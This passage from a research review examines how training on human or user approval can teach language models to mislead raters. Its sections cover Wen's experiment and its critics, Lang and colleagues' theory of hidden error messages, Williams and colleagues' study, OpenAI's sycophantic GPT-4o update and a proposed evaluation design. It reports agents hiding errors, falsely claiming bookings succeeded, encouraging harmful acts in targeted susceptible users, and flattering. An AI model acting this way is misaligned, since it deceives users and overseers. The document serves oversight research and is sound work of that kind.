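Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text. In another run, however, they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the new prompt. The agent still learned little, but its correctness no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the prompt must therefore have made some difference, but they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

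They found that roughly a third of the programming puzzles were too long for the agent to see in full. Its programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. They did not rerun the programming task, although the raters' accuracy fell on it too.

Wen's group replied that they left the information out deliberately, because people who judge long documents in practice have no time to read them either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice.

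The critics did not repeat the tests on people, so the measurements of the raters still stand. People who had the full story approved more of the agent's wrong answers after it was trained. The objection weakens the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect, since this agent's training gave little reward for being right. But developers also want to use supervision on questions that neither the agent nor the reward model can answer reliably, and the flawed set-up may be a fair model of that case. Both experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a current one.

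### When raters see only part of what the agent did

A reward model that has never seen the story resembles a person who judges a result without seeing how the agent got it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when developers train an agent on such judgements. In their model, a rater sees only some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the agent on what she believes happened. Let $J$ be the average real value of the agent's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value as the rater sees it. If $\bar E^{+}$ is the average amount by which she overestimates the agent and $\bar E^{-}$ the average amount by which she underestimates it, then

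$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$$

Training pushes the agent towards the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose the trained agent looks better than the best possible agent but is really worse, so its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower. The rater must then either overestimate it more than she would the best agent, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make its work look good. They compare such an agent to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to her adviser how much she did last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

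Their main example is an agent that installs two programs on a user's computer, the second of which may fail to install. The agent can run the second installation normally or add a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log. Suppose that the outcomes have these values:

- 11 if both programs work
- 1 if the agent installs the first and never tries the second
- −4 if the second fails and the log shows the error
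- −9 if the second fails and the agent hid the error

If the log does not mention the second program, the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried. She therefore values such a log at 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1, which is better than the −4 she gives to a visible error. The averages below assume that the installation works 80 per cent of the time.

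| | Errors shown | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real value | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Value as the rater sees it | 8.0 | 8.6 |

Training will teach the agent to hide errors until the rater suspects a hidden failure more than half the time. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on the example, the agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. If the second installation is likely to fail, the agent should not attempt it, but the rater will take the lack of output in the log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation and show her the error.

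The theory assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that raters choose sensibly given what they believe, apart from random noise. Real raters choose less sensibly than this, which Lang and colleagues expect to make the problem worse. Even a careful rater who reasons well can reward an agent for hiding things, because she can't see what the log leaves out.

Developers could try to correct for this if they knew what raters believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, and the raters approved. Ordinary training then rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. Lang and Forré would instead credit the approval to what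 the rater believed she saw, a grasp. They describe her belief as a list of features, each with a strength, and her score for an observation $o$ as

$$G(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_o(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

where $\epsilon_o(\omega)$ is how strongly she believes that feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much she values it. Suppose she gives 10 to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball, and 4 to one in which she believes it grasped the ball and scratched the table. A grasp is then worth 10 to her and a scratch −6. If the simulator shows that the hand in the first video never touched the ball, the developers can give that behaviour 0 and reserve the 10 for real grasps.

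This requires the developers to know both what the rater believed and what really happened. Some of the rater's values may also remain unknown. If she believes the table is scratched in every video where she sees a grasp, and in no other, the developers can learn from her scores only how much she values the two together. In small simulations by Lang and colleagues, allowing for the rater's limited view produced the right behaviour in three cases out of four. In the fourth, her feedback did not contain enough information to determine what she wanted. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to represent raters' beliefs but have not tested the idea. A simpler step is to ask raters, after each rating, what they think the agent did.

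### Training on users' clicks

An agent can do more with approval from users than with approval from hired raters, because the conversation tells it whom it is dealing with. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all the conversations. (Micah Carroll, who co-led this work, is also one of the critics of Wen's experiment.)

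Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In conversations modelled on therapy, the agent encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Lang predicts this behaviour in the example of the hidden error message.

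Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The agent learned to recognise these users from the description of their character and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. This behaviour would hardly change an average over all users, and if 2 per cent of people are susceptible, a random panel of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them.

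Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user was susceptible. The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed in data from ordinary safety training, in some runs as up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the agent's scores on the standard tests.
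- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task the agent stopped lying about bookings, but it began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users. Their result depends on some people rewarding harmful replies, which they assumed rather than measured, and they call the simulated feedback in one of their settings unrealistic. They did find the same pattern in a second family of models, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also point out that hired raters are safer in one respect, because the agent usually knows nothing about them and so can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. This protection is weaker when raters hold the conversations themselves, as Sparrow's did.

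### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how approval can mislead a developer at the last check before launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

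The second account, from 2 May, describes the tests behind the favourable results. The automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In the trial with a small group of users, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired replies, and how much people used the model. Each part of the update, including the new signal from users' clicks and the changes to how ChatGPT remembers past conversations, had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

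None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its launch process measured it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly dealt with users who had bad intentions. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch the update despite the testers' doubts.

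The update reached all users on 25 April. By the 27th, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its checks. It would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the numbers look good
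- give more weight to experts who talk to the model
- in some cases, invite volunteers to try a model before its release
- announce even minor updates

The trial with users could not have caught the problem reliably, because it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. If users liked flattery during training, they would like it in the trial too. The experts were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

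In the first account, OpenAI also promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This may not be enough, because rewarding continued use could also reward flattery. Participants in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. OpenAI published no figures in either account, so the episode is better evidence that the checks failed than that the clicks caused the sycophancy.

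### A test before and after training

Developers can find out whether an agent has learned to exploit their raters by testing people on the same questions before and after the agent is trained. Wen's experiment already includes most of this design.

1. Before training, set aside several hundred questions with gold labels. Keep the questions and labels out of the data for both the agent and the reward model.
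2. Save the untrained agent's answers, and later collect the trained agent's answers to the same questions.
3. Recruit new raters from the same source, and with the same qualifications, as the people whose ratings trained the agent. Give them the same instructions and time limit.
4. Mix the two sets of answers at random, without saying which is which, and never show anyone the same question twice.
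5. Compare the agent's correctness, the raters' approval of correct answers and their approval of wrong answers.

If the gold labels leak into training, the agent may answer the test questions correctly but few others. Raters who have already seen the untrained agent's answers may remember its mistakes, or may have become more suspicious, as Dissanayake's programmers perhaps did after learning their results. New raters avoid this problem, but they should be no more skilled than the old ones. Experts might catch errors that training has made harder for ordinary raters to notice, and the test results would then look reassuring even though the errors remained in the training data.

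Using the same questions before and after training matters because training can make an agent's remaining mistakes harder to spot on average without making any answer more deceptive. The agent in the earlier example got 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and raters approved 30 per cent of the wrong answers. Suppose half of these were obvious mistakes, which raters approved 10 per cent of the time, and half were subtle ones, which they approved 50 per cent of the time. If training corrects all the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, approval of wrong answers rises from 30 to 50 per cent, although the agent has only improved. On the 200 questions that the agent got wrong both times, approval stays at 50 per cent. A rise in approval on those questions would mean that the answers themselves had become more convincing.

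This comparison needs many wrong answers. Wen's team chose questions so that both versions answered about 100 of them wrongly. With about 100 wrong answers, a rise from 30 to 48 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a 10-point rise could easily be due to chance.

The average can also hide a change that affects only a few people. Developers testing an agent trained on users' ratings should therefore include conversations with different kinds of users, taken from the same sources as the training data, and report the worst results separately. Advice may have no gold label, so they could have two simulated users describe the same dispute from opposite sides and check whether the agent tells both that they are right.

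Test questions become less useful when they are reused. If a developer trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the best results, that version may have scored highest partly by luck on these particular questions, or because the test cannot detect its errors. The developer can guard against this by keeping some questions for a single final test.

If raters do worse after the agent is trained, developers may want to give them a rating assistant or let them read a debate. Developers should test that help on the trained agent's answers, because an assistant that catches the untrained agent's mistakes may miss the ones that remain after training. Wen and colleagues observe that few studies of such help have tested it on errors subtle enough to mislead people.
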